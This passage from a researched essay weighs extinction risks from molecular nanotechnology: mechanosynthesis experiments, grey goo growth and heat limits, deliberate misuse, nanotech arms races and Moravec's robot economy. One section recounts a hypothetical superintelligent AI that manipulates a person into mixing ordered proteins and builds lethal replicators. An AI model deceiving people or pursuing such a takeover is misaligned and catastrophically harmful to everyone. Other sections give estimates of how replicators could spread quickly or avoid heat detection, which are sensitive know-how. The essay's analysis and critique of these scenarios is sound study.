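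CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that has published papers co-written by Freitas and Merkle, has gone further towards Drexler's proposal. A microscope's metal needle is a poor chemical tool because researchers have little control over the arrangement of atoms at its tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how the company therefore reversed the usual setup. Identical tool molecules stand on a silicon surface, and the microscope lowers the workpiece, a flat-ended silicon probe, onto them. Each molecule is used both to image the workpiece and to react with it. The company first used the method to remove hydrogen atoms.

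*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reported moving a pair of carbon atoms from a tool to a workpiece, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The team used a voltage to knock two hydrogen atoms off the workpiece, and removed a protective iodine atom from the tool to expose the reactive carbon pair. They then switched the voltage off and brought the workpiece towards the tool, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each attempt and taking a picture after each, until the carbon pair moved across.

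The team successfully transferred a pair of carbon atoms in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. It arranged nine pairs in an X. It also added new pairs to existing ones, producing chains of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported on silicon before. Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of placing all eight atoms without an error.

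A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the result depends on bond strengths. The team pressed the same tool against bare silicon, with no hydrogen to protect the surrounding sites. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon to strengthen its hold on the fragment, and also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts and never left its carbon behind. The team used it to carve an L-shaped hole by removing about ten atoms.

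These results contradict Smalley's basic objection. A single tool made a chosen reaction happen at a chosen site, without an enzyme or liquid. Atoms did stick to the tool, as he had warned, but the chemists could control what stuck to what. His claim that only a short list of reactions would work this way has held up better. So far the company has reported removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms, all on one kind of crystal.

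An assembler is still a very long way off. Building Drexler's four-million-atom manipulator arm two atoms at a time would take two million steps. To have an even chance of finishing without an error, the machine could fail only about once in three million steps. The carbon tool fails about once in fifteen. Correcting errors would allow a much higher failure rate, and Blue and colleagues did remove stray silicon atoms that one step had left behind. Speed is another obstacle, because at Drexler's million operations a second there would be no time to stop and take pictures. The company's structures also do not move or build anything, and chemists make the tools by conventional synthesis, so the system's closure, in the terms of the previous section, is practically zero.

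All three papers come from a company that hopes to sell the technology. The company treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, although it will consider requests from academics. A successful replication by an independent laboratory would therefore greatly strengthen the evidence.

### Diamondoid bacteria

Writing on artificial intelligence has brought molecular machines back into the dispute about extinction. In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI far smarter than people that orders custom proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic replicators made of diamond-like material that spread through the air and kill everyone. Drexler proposed essentially the same route from proteins to rigid machines in 1981.

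A physicist writing under the name titotal published a detailed criticism in 2023, arguing that experimenters had made very little progress on diamond-like mechanosynthesis and that there was no good reason to expect such machines soon. The 2026 experiments weaken part of that criticism by showing that carbon placement works, though on silicon and at a temperature where air freezes solid. Most of the criticism still holds. Nobody has built any part of a free-range replicator, which is what the imagined bacteria would be.

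The usual reply is that human progress is a poor guide, because people have worked on the problem slowly and with little money, and a much more intelligent designer might skip their dead ends or find a route they never considered. This is a reasonable objection to any forecast that simply extends the human record. How much time intelligence would save depends on how much of the work is thinking rather than experiment. The Ottawa team calculated that the two competing bonds in its carbon tool were so close in strength that it could not reliably predict which would break, so it found out by trying. A better designer might have calculated the answer, but it would still have to do so for thousands of reactions. These include the reactions by which a soft protein machine in water is supposed to build a hard machine that works without water, a step nobody has yet demonstrated.

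## Grey goo: whether replicators could consume the living world

In a few sentences of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, could crowd out real plants and cover the world in inedible foliage. Tough "bacteria" that eat almost anything could spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler thought such replicators could easily be too tough, small and fast-spreading to stop, at least if nobody had prepared.

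The bacterial version, which people usually mean by grey goo, depends on four premises:

1. A machine can digest many kinds of living matter.
2. It can outgrow the natural organisms that compete with it.
3. It can spread over the whole world.
4. It can do all this before anyone can respond.

Robert Freitas tried to quantify these premises in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), published in April 2000, the month Joy's essay appeared. He renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. He assumed that somebody had already built a working free-range replicator and calculated how fast it could consume the living world.

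### What the machines would eat

Living things would be a better raw material than rock for replicators made mostly of carbon. The Earth's crust contains about 320 parts per million of carbon and very little usable energy, whereas living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and releases energy when it burns.

*The Woody Planet* estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which about 315 billion is in the trunks and stems of trees. A machine that could digest only wood would therefore have more than half of the total available to it. Microbes deep underground would be hard to reach. *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* estimates that they hold 23 to 31 billion tonnes of carbon.

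Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a machine that consumes only one material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. Both are uniform and rich in energy, and traffic would carry the machine from road to road. The world's asphalt weighs only about 0.6 per cent as much as its living things, so a machine restricted to asphalt would ruin the roads and then run out of material.

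### Two hours on paper

Freitas started with the simplest formula for exponential growth:

M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, M(t) is the total mass after time t, and τ is the time the machines take to build their own mass. Freitas put the smallest plausible replicator at 70 million atoms, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. It would have two of Drexler's manipulator arms and a simple computer. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, the two would need 35 seconds to place 70 million, and Freitas allowed 100 seconds.

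He estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. That is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 76, so the conversion takes 76τ, or 7,600 seconds (a little over two hours).

The formula assumes that every part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is in place. If each copy has to be complete before it can build anything, the population doubles every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings needed for the conversion take about three hours.

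The result depends heavily on τ and hardly at all on the size of the first machine. A machine a thousand times heavier would need only ten fewer doublings. Drexler's 1986 estimate, which Freitas and Merkle quote, was for a machine of a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. It would need a little over a day to complete the conversion. Freitas also considered arms that move a hundred times faster, which would reduce τ to about one second and the whole conversion to 76 seconds. He thought this was probably unachievable because the arms would run hot and make too many errors.

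No machine could follow this curve to the end, because the formula assumes that every replicator always has food within reach and can always get rid of its heat.

### Distance and scarce elements

Replicators carried by the wind at about 10 metres a second would need around 30 days to cover the Earth from one release site. Growth would slow long before then, because machines in the middle of a colony would have consumed everything around them and only those near the edge could still feed. The edge of a spreading patch grows in proportion to its width, which is far slower than the growth of a population that keeps doubling.

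Anyone who releases replicators on purpose can get around this limit by starting them in many places. Freitas calculated that the machines would need only about six hours to spread from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, and about 40 minutes from a million. Kurzweil's *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes a release in two stages. The machines would first spread quietly for several weeks, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, or about one kilogram of carbon worldwide on Freitas's figures. They would then multiply where they are, consuming the rest in about 50 doublings over 90 minutes.

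Scarce elements are another limit. Published designs for molecular machines contained 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body, which Freitas used as a stand-in for living matter, contains about 0.2 per cent. He calculated that waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, stretching a two-hour copying time to about three and a half days. This is a weak obstacle because a designer could look for parts that need less sulphur, and one design he examined was already more than 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

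### Waste heat

Freitas considered waste heat the most restrictive physical limit. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would release about 100 megajoules of heat, unless the designer made a special effort to save energy. If replicators built trillions of tonnes of themselves in two hours, the heat would burn the biomass before they could consume it.

The heat has to leave the Earth as radiation, and a warmer planet radiates more. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, an Earth without replicators has an average temperature of 281 kelvin, or about 8°C. If it warms by 4°C, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. Replicators could therefore give off 10¹⁶ watts continuously without warming it any further. The shortest possible time for their last doubling is

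t = heat released in the last doubling ÷ extra heat radiated each second

Freitas estimated that the last doubling would release about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. At 10¹⁶ watts, that would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. He chose 4°C of warming because he thought climatologists would notice it immediately. Faster replicators would make the Earth hotter, and people would notice them sooner. The last doubling would take about four months at an average temperature of 27°C, and about twelve days at the boiling point of water.

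The oceans could absorb all the energy in the living world while warming by only about a hundredth of a degree. But most of the heat would stay close to the replicators, because they would mostly be on trees and other plants, and air conducts heat poorly.

Freitas's abstract gives 20 months for the whole process, but in his table that is the time for the last doubling alone. When heat limits the rate of building, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the heat-limited doublings together take about twice as long as the last one, or more than three years at 4°C of warming. In his example at 27°C, heat starts to limit the replicators when they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

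### How much time the heat limit allows

Even on Freitas's other assumptions, the last doubling would take about ten weeks rather than 20 months. He calculated that it would release 5 × 10²³ joules by counting 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. Drexler's estimate was for every kilogram of finished product, and the last doubling produces only about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of machines. Building them would release about 6 × 10²² joules. Freitas also estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, so machines that live on it could not give off five times as much in one doubling. Using sunlight would not add the missing heat, because that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway.

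Newer estimates of global biomass shorten this time further. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* also uses 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure. Halving the biomass removes only one of the 109 doublings, or about 70 of the 7,600 seconds. But it also halves the heat released, so the last heat-limited doubling takes half as long. The biomass estimates remain uncertain by about a factor of ten for large organisms and a hundred for small ones, according to *The sizes of life*.

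Energy efficiency matters even more. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might cut waste heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, although nobody had a design that could do so. The table shows how long the last doubling would take at 4°C of warming.

| Basis of the calculation | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's published figures | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
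| Counting heat only for machines built | 10 weeks | 1 week | 1.7 hours |
| Also using the newer biomass estimate | 5 weeks | 3.6 days | 50 minutes |

Waste heat would warn people that replicators were spreading, but it would protect them only if somebody had a way to respond. Replicators would slow down enough to keep the warming at 4°C only if somebody had designed them to hide. Others could keep multiplying until water boiled or their food charred, and by then the heat would have killed everyone.

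### Grey plankton, dust and lichens

Freitas also described four indirect routes to the same result:

- **Grey plankton** would grow on the seabed, feeding on frozen methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, and then move onto land. The sea holds more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas calculated that thermometers near the seabed could detect them at about 20,000 tonnes, when they had used roughly a billionth of that carbon.
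- **Grey dust** would float in the air, build itself from atmospheric gases and run on sunlight until it blocked the Sun.
- **Grey lichens** would build themselves from silicon, aluminium and other elements in rock, again using sunlight. Even if they covered all the land from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the living world.
- **Malicious replicators** would multiply quietly, stop copying themselves at a chosen moment and then destroy living things without eating them.

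Grey dust is the fastest scenario. In Freitas's version, each replicator is about half a micrometre across, including a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, and copies itself in about 46 minutes. The dust dims sunlight by 1 per cent after 1.85 days and blocks it completely after 2.0 days. If people first noticed the dimming at 1 per cent, they would have about three and a half hours to act. These times ignore how long the dust takes to spread, so they assume it is released from many places at once. The dust would also have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas thought this would be very difficult, and Finney doubted it was possible.

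Once the dust blocks the Sun, it cuts off its own power, and its total mass grows at a steady rate instead of doubling. Freitas proposed clearing the air with robots that do not replicate. A million launch sites would each send up 88 kilograms of these robots, which would spread a fine net around the planet and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. But any speck of dust that slipped through could start the process again.

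### The argument of May 2000

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined in time for people to stop it. He recommended infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth, research on defences and a moratorium on foraging machines. In May 2000 the programmer Hal Finney challenged that conclusion on Extropians, an email list for transhumanists. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for supplying hard numbers but thought his strategic analysis was much too optimistic.

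Finney called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that replicators would spread slowly to avoid warming the planet, yet people would not notice the destruction of New York. Replicators that cannot stay hidden have no reason to spread slowly. He added that a designer who wanted to hide them would try to reduce their waste heat. Plants already take up carbon at about 38 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

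Freitas had proposed about 10²¹ microscopic robots to protect every plant and animal from replicators less efficient than green plants. The robots would enter and inspect every non-bacterial cell about once a year. Finney's strongest objection was that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone had built it.

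Yudkowsky, whom Freitas had thanked for comments on earlier drafts, agreed with Finney the next day. He doubted that military replicators would remain passive until a net collected them. If sentries inside a body could detect the replicators, the replicators might detect the sentries too and hide. He compared Freitas's analysis to calculating that a computer almost always rejects a wrong password, then concluding that the internet is secure.

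Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper before publication and prepared its web version, defended it. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and energy-efficient. Moving molecules quickly produces heat, and nearly reversible chemistry has to proceed slowly. He expected early molecular machines to waste more energy than living cells, which evolution has improved over billions of years. He also thought the difference between seven months and twenty hardly mattered. People who had prepared could deploy defences within days or weeks, and an extra year would not help those who had not taken the threat seriously.

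Bradbury also argued that the first defences could be simpler than Finney assumed. Infrared sensors could detect hot spots, and people could destroy any replicators they found there with particle beams or even a propane torch, since breaking a complex machine takes much less energy than building one. Robot defenders could come later, as replicators improved. Bradbury wrote that with enough monitoring, people would know the very day somebody released replicators.

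Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, objected that satellites can detect only exposed hot spots. Replicators might be hidden, and might spread unnoticed before they began to multiply quickly. He thought defenders would need sensors and weapons throughout the landscape, which would take a long time to build and debug.

Finney then imagined somebody scattering billions of rock-coated seeds as dust over many months, which would create too many hot spots for anyone to torch. Using Freitas's figures, Finney calculated that such a population would take about ten minutes to go from giving off enough heat to warm the planet by 4°C to giving off enough to boil it. Better sensors would gain only a little time, because an hour earlier the replicators would have been too few to detect.

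Bradbury was right that satellites could find a handful of early outbreaks and people could burn them. In answer to the scattered seeds, he argued that deserts, polar regions and most of the ocean have too little food for rapid growth, so defenders could keep their weapons there. He also thought that anyone irrational enough to destroy all life would probably lack the resources to do it. Finney replied that billions of seeds could still land where food was plentiful. Bradbury's remaining defence therefore depends on his judgement about people, which calculations of heat or wind cannot settle.

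### What bacteria tell us

Bradbury also noted that the world is full of replicators, yet nobody has seen one kind take it over. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. A bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram would need about 100 doublings to reach the final mass in Freitas's calculation, which would take less than a day and a half at 20 minutes each. Bacteria have not done this in more than three billion years because they run out of food or foul their surroundings, and other organisms eat them. Freitas adds that the fastest ones digest only a few substances and need the right temperature and acidity.

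There is good evidence that fast copying alone would not let a machine consume the living world. The machine would also have to be tough and have a broad diet, and no organism has combined these three traits well enough to displace all other life.

Bacteria have not consumed the living world, but this is weaker evidence that machines very different from bacteria could not. Predators and viruses help limit bacteria but might be unable to attack a machine made of diamond. Such a design may also never have evolved, as Drexler argued about graphite skeletons. Food and heat would still limit the machine.

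The fact that no microbe has ever consumed the whole living world is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if one had. A smaller disaster would have left people to report it, but nobody has reported a microbe eating even one island bare. Some microbes have transformed the world, however. Starting more than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, over many millions of years.

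### Killing people without eating everything

Replicators could cause human extinction without consuming the whole biosphere, and people could survive the loss of a large part of it. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter a year to outpace regrowth. Replicators only a little faster than this minimum would take decades to consume the biosphere, giving people a long time to fight them.

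A replicator that ate only grasses would destroy wheat, rice and maize while leaving the forests standing. Billions of people might starve, but extinction would also require the deaths of everyone who had stored food, could catch fish or could grow crops in sealed buildings. If a few thousand survived and rebuilt, the disaster would be endurable in Bostrom's sense.

Grey dust would be harder to survive because it would stop plants growing both on land and at sea. It would also need only about 370 million tonnes of material to block the Sun, roughly a three-thousandth of the final mass in the main scenario. People with stored food and another source of power could still survive for a while, and the defenders would no longer face exponential growth.

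Replicators that attack people directly would need the least mass. In his malicious scenario, Freitas imagined replicators that have already entered a human body and drill through its tissue. He calculated that about 40 grams of them could kill a person in one second. By his formula, 0.15 grams would be enough to kill a person in a day, which comes to about 1,200 tonnes for eight billion people. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building them would release less heat than the Earth receives from the Sun in a thousandth of a second, so monitoring the planet's temperature would not reveal them. Unlike runaway grey goo, these machines would require somebody to design them to kill and find a way to get them into everyone. Treder (2004) warned in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, which announced Phoenix and Drexler's paper, that fear of runaway machines was diverting attention from more serious risks of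 molecular manufacturing.

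## Deliberate misuse by states and small groups

People who worry that somebody might deliberately build a replicator or a similar weapon often conflate the claim that a small group could destroy humanity using knowledge alone with the claim that states could do so through an arms race. A small group could succeed only if the weapon were cheap and easy to make. A state has the resources to build a more difficult weapon, but its leaders usually want to survive the weapon's use.

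Bostrom made both claims in 2002 under the heading "deliberate misuse of nanotechnology". He put such misuse first in a rough ranking of the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, well above accidental grey goo.

### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy mostly feared small groups. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" because he expected GNR weapons to need neither the rare materials of a nuclear bomb nor the large facilities of past biological and chemical programmes. He also expected self-replication to amplify the harm. He wrote that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, and he was reminded of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist spreads a new disease to avenge his murdered family.

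Joy was right that the materials are easy to get, since carbon is everywhere and germs grow on common nutrients, but a weapon can still be hard to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried nine times between 1990 and 1994 to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo. According to the National Academies, it failed every time despite considerable money, effort and talent. One of its mistakes was to obtain a vaccine strain of anthrax, which does not kill. Microbiologists learn much of what they know through practice, including how to notice such a mistake.

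Aum's failures are only limited evidence, partly because they happened more than thirty years ago and a group starting today would have better tools. The cult also chose agents that do not spread easily from person to person. Botulinum toxin is a poison, and people very rarely catch anthrax from one another. Aum therefore had to deliver its weapon to every victim, whereas with a contagious germ it would have needed to infect only the first few.

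Bostrom describes how an Australian team accidentally made a deadlier form of mousepox while trying to develop a contraceptive virus for controlling mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and the team published the work openly. The virus does not affect people. The researchers had a laboratory and years of training, so the episode does not show that an amateur could do the same.

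Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines. This would protect people only if an attacker needed the machine as well as the knowledge.

Knowledge alone is far from enough to build molecular machines today. The most advanced published work moves carbon atoms in pairs, using a microscope that operates near absolute zero. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) expected the first serious effort to build assemblers to cost billions of dollars and to be far beyond a small team. He also thought the cost would fall steeply for anyone who started later.

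Joy's claim would become much stronger if nanofactories were common. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, retells a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer whose free program generates computer viruses. The user names the virus, chooses what damage it should do and receives a three-kilobyte file. Unskilled people can release viruses made with programs that skilled people wrote because almost everybody already has a computer. A nanofactory that could build anything from a downloaded design would make physical weapons just as easy to distribute, although somebody would still have to design them.

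That designer would have trouble testing a runaway replicator, because an outdoor test would release it, and calculation is a poor substitute. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The bomb yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had expected to do nothing added to the explosion. A small group would have far fewer experts to predict the behaviour of a much more complicated machine. Someone who alters an existing germ has an easier task, since the germ already reproduces, though the alteration may make it spread less well.

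Even a successful germ would probably leave survivors. To cause extinction, it would have to reach people on remote islands and kill those who were resistant. Bostrom imagines a "doomsday virus" that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. It would infect people who planned to seal themselves off at the first reports of illness, but the delay would not help it kill people who were resistant.

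Joy also pointed out that a nanotechnological weapon might attack only one region or one genetic group, so the attacker would not have to be suicidal. More people might then be willing to use it, but if it worked as intended, everyone outside the targeted region or group would survive. The most plausible way for a small group to cause human extinction is therefore to release a free-range replicator, which is also the hardest of these weapons to build.

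### Weapons that do not copy themselves

Phoenix and Drexler expected armies to prefer weapons that do not replicate, because these would be easier to build and "more likely to draw investment", in the words of a passage Freitas quotes. They therefore wanted people to treat molecular manufacturing mainly as a problem of military competition and arms control.

Armies want weapons they can direct and stop. A machine that lives on plants allows neither, and the equipment it needs to digest them adds no firepower. Gubrud made a similar argument about a replicating germ that kills people with particular DNA. He thought such a germ was possible but would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose weapons no longer needed people to run them.

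The factories would copy themselves even if the weapons did not. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, imagines portable appliances that produce their own weight in goods every day. With the doubling described earlier, one kilogram of appliances would become about a million tonnes in thirty days. Their owner could then switch them to making weapons and produce about a million tonnes a day for as long as the raw materials lasted.

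Treder helped found the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Its 2003 report predicted that weapons and surveillance devices would become "small, cheap, powerful, and very numerous", according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). Gubrud's examples range from guns with self-guided bullets to insect-sized machines for spying and sabotage. IEET's *Systems of Mass Disruption* predicts that huge numbers of simple devices will replace nuclear, chemical and biological warheads, leaving much less to detect.

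*Nano-tech* reports that David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Foresight conference in 1995 that molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power.

### How an arms race could lead to war

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could do so fairly reliably, largely because missile submarines are hard to find. Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to undermine this. Vast numbers of tiny sensors could find the submarines, and insect-sized machines could disable missiles on land. Cheap interceptors and deep shelters would then protect people from most of the remaining missiles. A government might come to believe it could win a nuclear war.

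Strategists call an arms race unstable when getting ahead brings a large advantage, and a crisis unstable when striking first brings one. Gubrud argued that self-copying factories would cause both kinds of instability. Suppose two equally matched countries have factories that copy themselves in 15 minutes, his figure for an advanced system. If one country starts an hour late, it is four doublings behind, and its rival has 16 times as many factories. The rival's growth stops when it runs out of material, and the late starter catches up an hour after that. Both governments therefore know that the leader has only a short time in which to attack with overwhelming force.

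Striking first would be especially tempting at sea and in orbit, where the two sides' weapons would be mixed together. An attacker could hit all of the victim's weapons at once, before they received the order to fire back.

Treder added that countries able to make everything at home would have less reason to stay on good terms with their trading partners. He also expected more countries to acquire this technology than have acquired nuclear weapons, and thought rival groups within a country might use it in coups and civil wars.

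Treder and Gubrud seem to disagree about inspection, but both could be right. Treder thought it would be nearly impossible to know how much a neighbour could soon produce. Gubrud thought inspectors could confirm that nobody was stockpiling enormous quantities of arms, if governments let them in. Inspectors can count existing weapons but not those a factory could make by next week. If a government expelled the inspectors, its rivals might have only days to respond.

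There are good reasons to doubt that events would move so fast. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special feedstock, and nobody could deliver a million tonnes of it in a few hours. Nuclear powers that felt threatened could build more warheads and hide them better. Treder concedes that not knowing an enemy's strength might make leaders more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests that the technology might favour defensive weapons, or weapons less dangerous to humanity than nuclear ones. Gubrud and Treder cannot show that deterrence would fail, though they make a good case that it could.

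However, their argument does not depend entirely on assemblers. Gubrud noted that any fully automated production system can in principle copy itself, including ordinary factories run by artificial intelligence. Such factories would probably copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, which would give governments more time to negotiate.

A war between such states would probably leave survivors, because the winner would have no military reason to hunt down everyone in neutral countries. Extinction would have to be a side effect, and Gubrud describes one way this could happen. Radiation damages tiny machines, so governments might build weapons that stop them by making whole regions radioactive, and the radiation would also kill living things.

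Speakers at a conference that Reason magazine covered thought nanotechnology could cause extinction but nuclear war could not. In 2002, Bostrom was less sure that humanity would survive a nuclear war, because its effects on the climate were poorly understood, future arsenals might be larger, and survivors living in Stone Age conditions might die out later. He counted this uncertainty as an existential risk, as he did with the first atomic test, but it does not make extinction the likely result.

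One country might also gain a large enough lead to disarm all the others, perhaps with few casualties. Gubrud thought such a large lead was unlikely. If it happened and the winner ruled badly forever, the result could be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom turns Joy's worry into a general claim about technology. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it.

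To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but other people would eventually rediscover the method. The government would have to confiscate glass and batteries and watch everyone closely, and people would probably still destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

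The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means the present situation, in which:

- police cannot reliably stop people from committing crimes in secret;
- no global authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states;
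- people have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers states as well as small groups. A technology that made it safe to strike first could push even ordinary, self-interested governments into a devastating war. Bostrom also includes unforeseen accidents and harms that build up from many small actions, as in global warming.

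The danger from small groups depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same effort produced a germ capable of killing billions, a single release by one group could do so. If 1,000 groups could make such a germ, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

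Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as groups that would probably have used such a weapon. Aum is good evidence that willing groups exist, but it also shows that willingness is not enough. The calculation should therefore count only willing groups that also have the necessary skill, and nobody knows how many there would be.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for "devastation" is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, so someone who rejects Joy's fears of extinction could still accept the hypothesis.

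The main objection is that the remedy could enable oppression. Bostrom says that guarding against weapons almost anyone could make would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the weapon was invented. Whoever controlled that system could use it to crush all opposition, and a world government would have no foreign rivals to help overthrow it. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists "worldwide oppressive governance" as a separate danger, alongside global war.

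Bostrom's own definitions strengthen this objection. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, whereas humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its population. Someone could accept the whole hypothesis and still refuse the surveillance because it risks a permanent loss to prevent a temporary one. The case for surveillance would be much stronger if a small group could cause extinction, but that is the least well-supported part of Joy's argument.

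Bostrom replies that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. They might, but it is hard to know that surveillance is necessary before anyone has invented the weapon. He also proposes narrower measures for biology, including background checks for some laboratory workers and licences for amateurs. These would not stop someone who could make a weapon from household materials, but they could make it harder to produce a dangerous germ, and they would not require surveillance of the whole population.

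## Robots that build robots, and whether they would displace people

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that robots could drive humans extinct without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for the necessities of life. His robots would have to build more robots, but they could use ordinary factories, mines and power stations, whereas grey goo would have to digest leaves and survive in soil.

### Moravec's argument

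In the passage from *Robot* that Joy quotes, Moravec argues roughly as follows:

1. Robots become better than people at all work.
2. In a completely free market, robot companies compete with one another for matter, energy and space.
3. Their bidding pushes prices beyond human reach, and people who cannot afford the necessities of life die out.
4. Governments can prevent this, "perhaps for a long while", by taxing the robot companies and supporting people with the money.

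Moravec compares people to South America's marsupials. He writes that after the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, slightly more efficient placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials in only a few thousand years.

Palaeontologists have since tested this story on the sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials that included a sabre-toothed species. Northern carnivores began to arrive at about the time sparassodont extinctions sped up, but *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* reports that the diversity of the newcomers had no effect on the sparassodonts' extinction rate. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American* sabre-tooth also fails to support the competition theory. Opossums, which are true marsupials, still live in South America.

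Moravec could have used a better example, such as the many species that people have wiped out. But no other animal has owned property, voted or designed its own competitors, so his argument depends on whether those advantages would protect people.

### Would people be priced out?

Moravec's timetable has slipped, at least for robot bodies. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected person-sized machines with roughly the abilities of a lizard to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and robots with human intellect by 2040. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, while AI systems have begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Moravec had noticed this imbalance in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where he wrote that reasoning is much easier for computers than seeing and moving.

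Damon Binder, a physicist who studies AI risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects the imbalance to disappear. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a machine, as people have done by remote control to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Remote control shows that robot bodies are already good enough for much skilled work, but not when the software will be good enough to replace the human operator. Binder says current systems are not close.

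Even if robots did everything better, people could still find work, but the pay might not keep them alive. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces people who cost $30 an hour. If it lasted five years, it would cost about 70 cents an hour before electricity and repairs. Employers would have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

People also have income besides wages. Moravec pointed out in 1993 that shareholders go on collecting dividends after machines replace the workers. Prices could cause human extinction only if everyone lost such property, and the passage that Joy quotes does not explain how that would happen. It might happen if robot companies came to own themselves or governments stopped enforcing people's property rights. Otherwise, billions of people who own nothing could starve because of market prices, while the owners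 became richer than ever.

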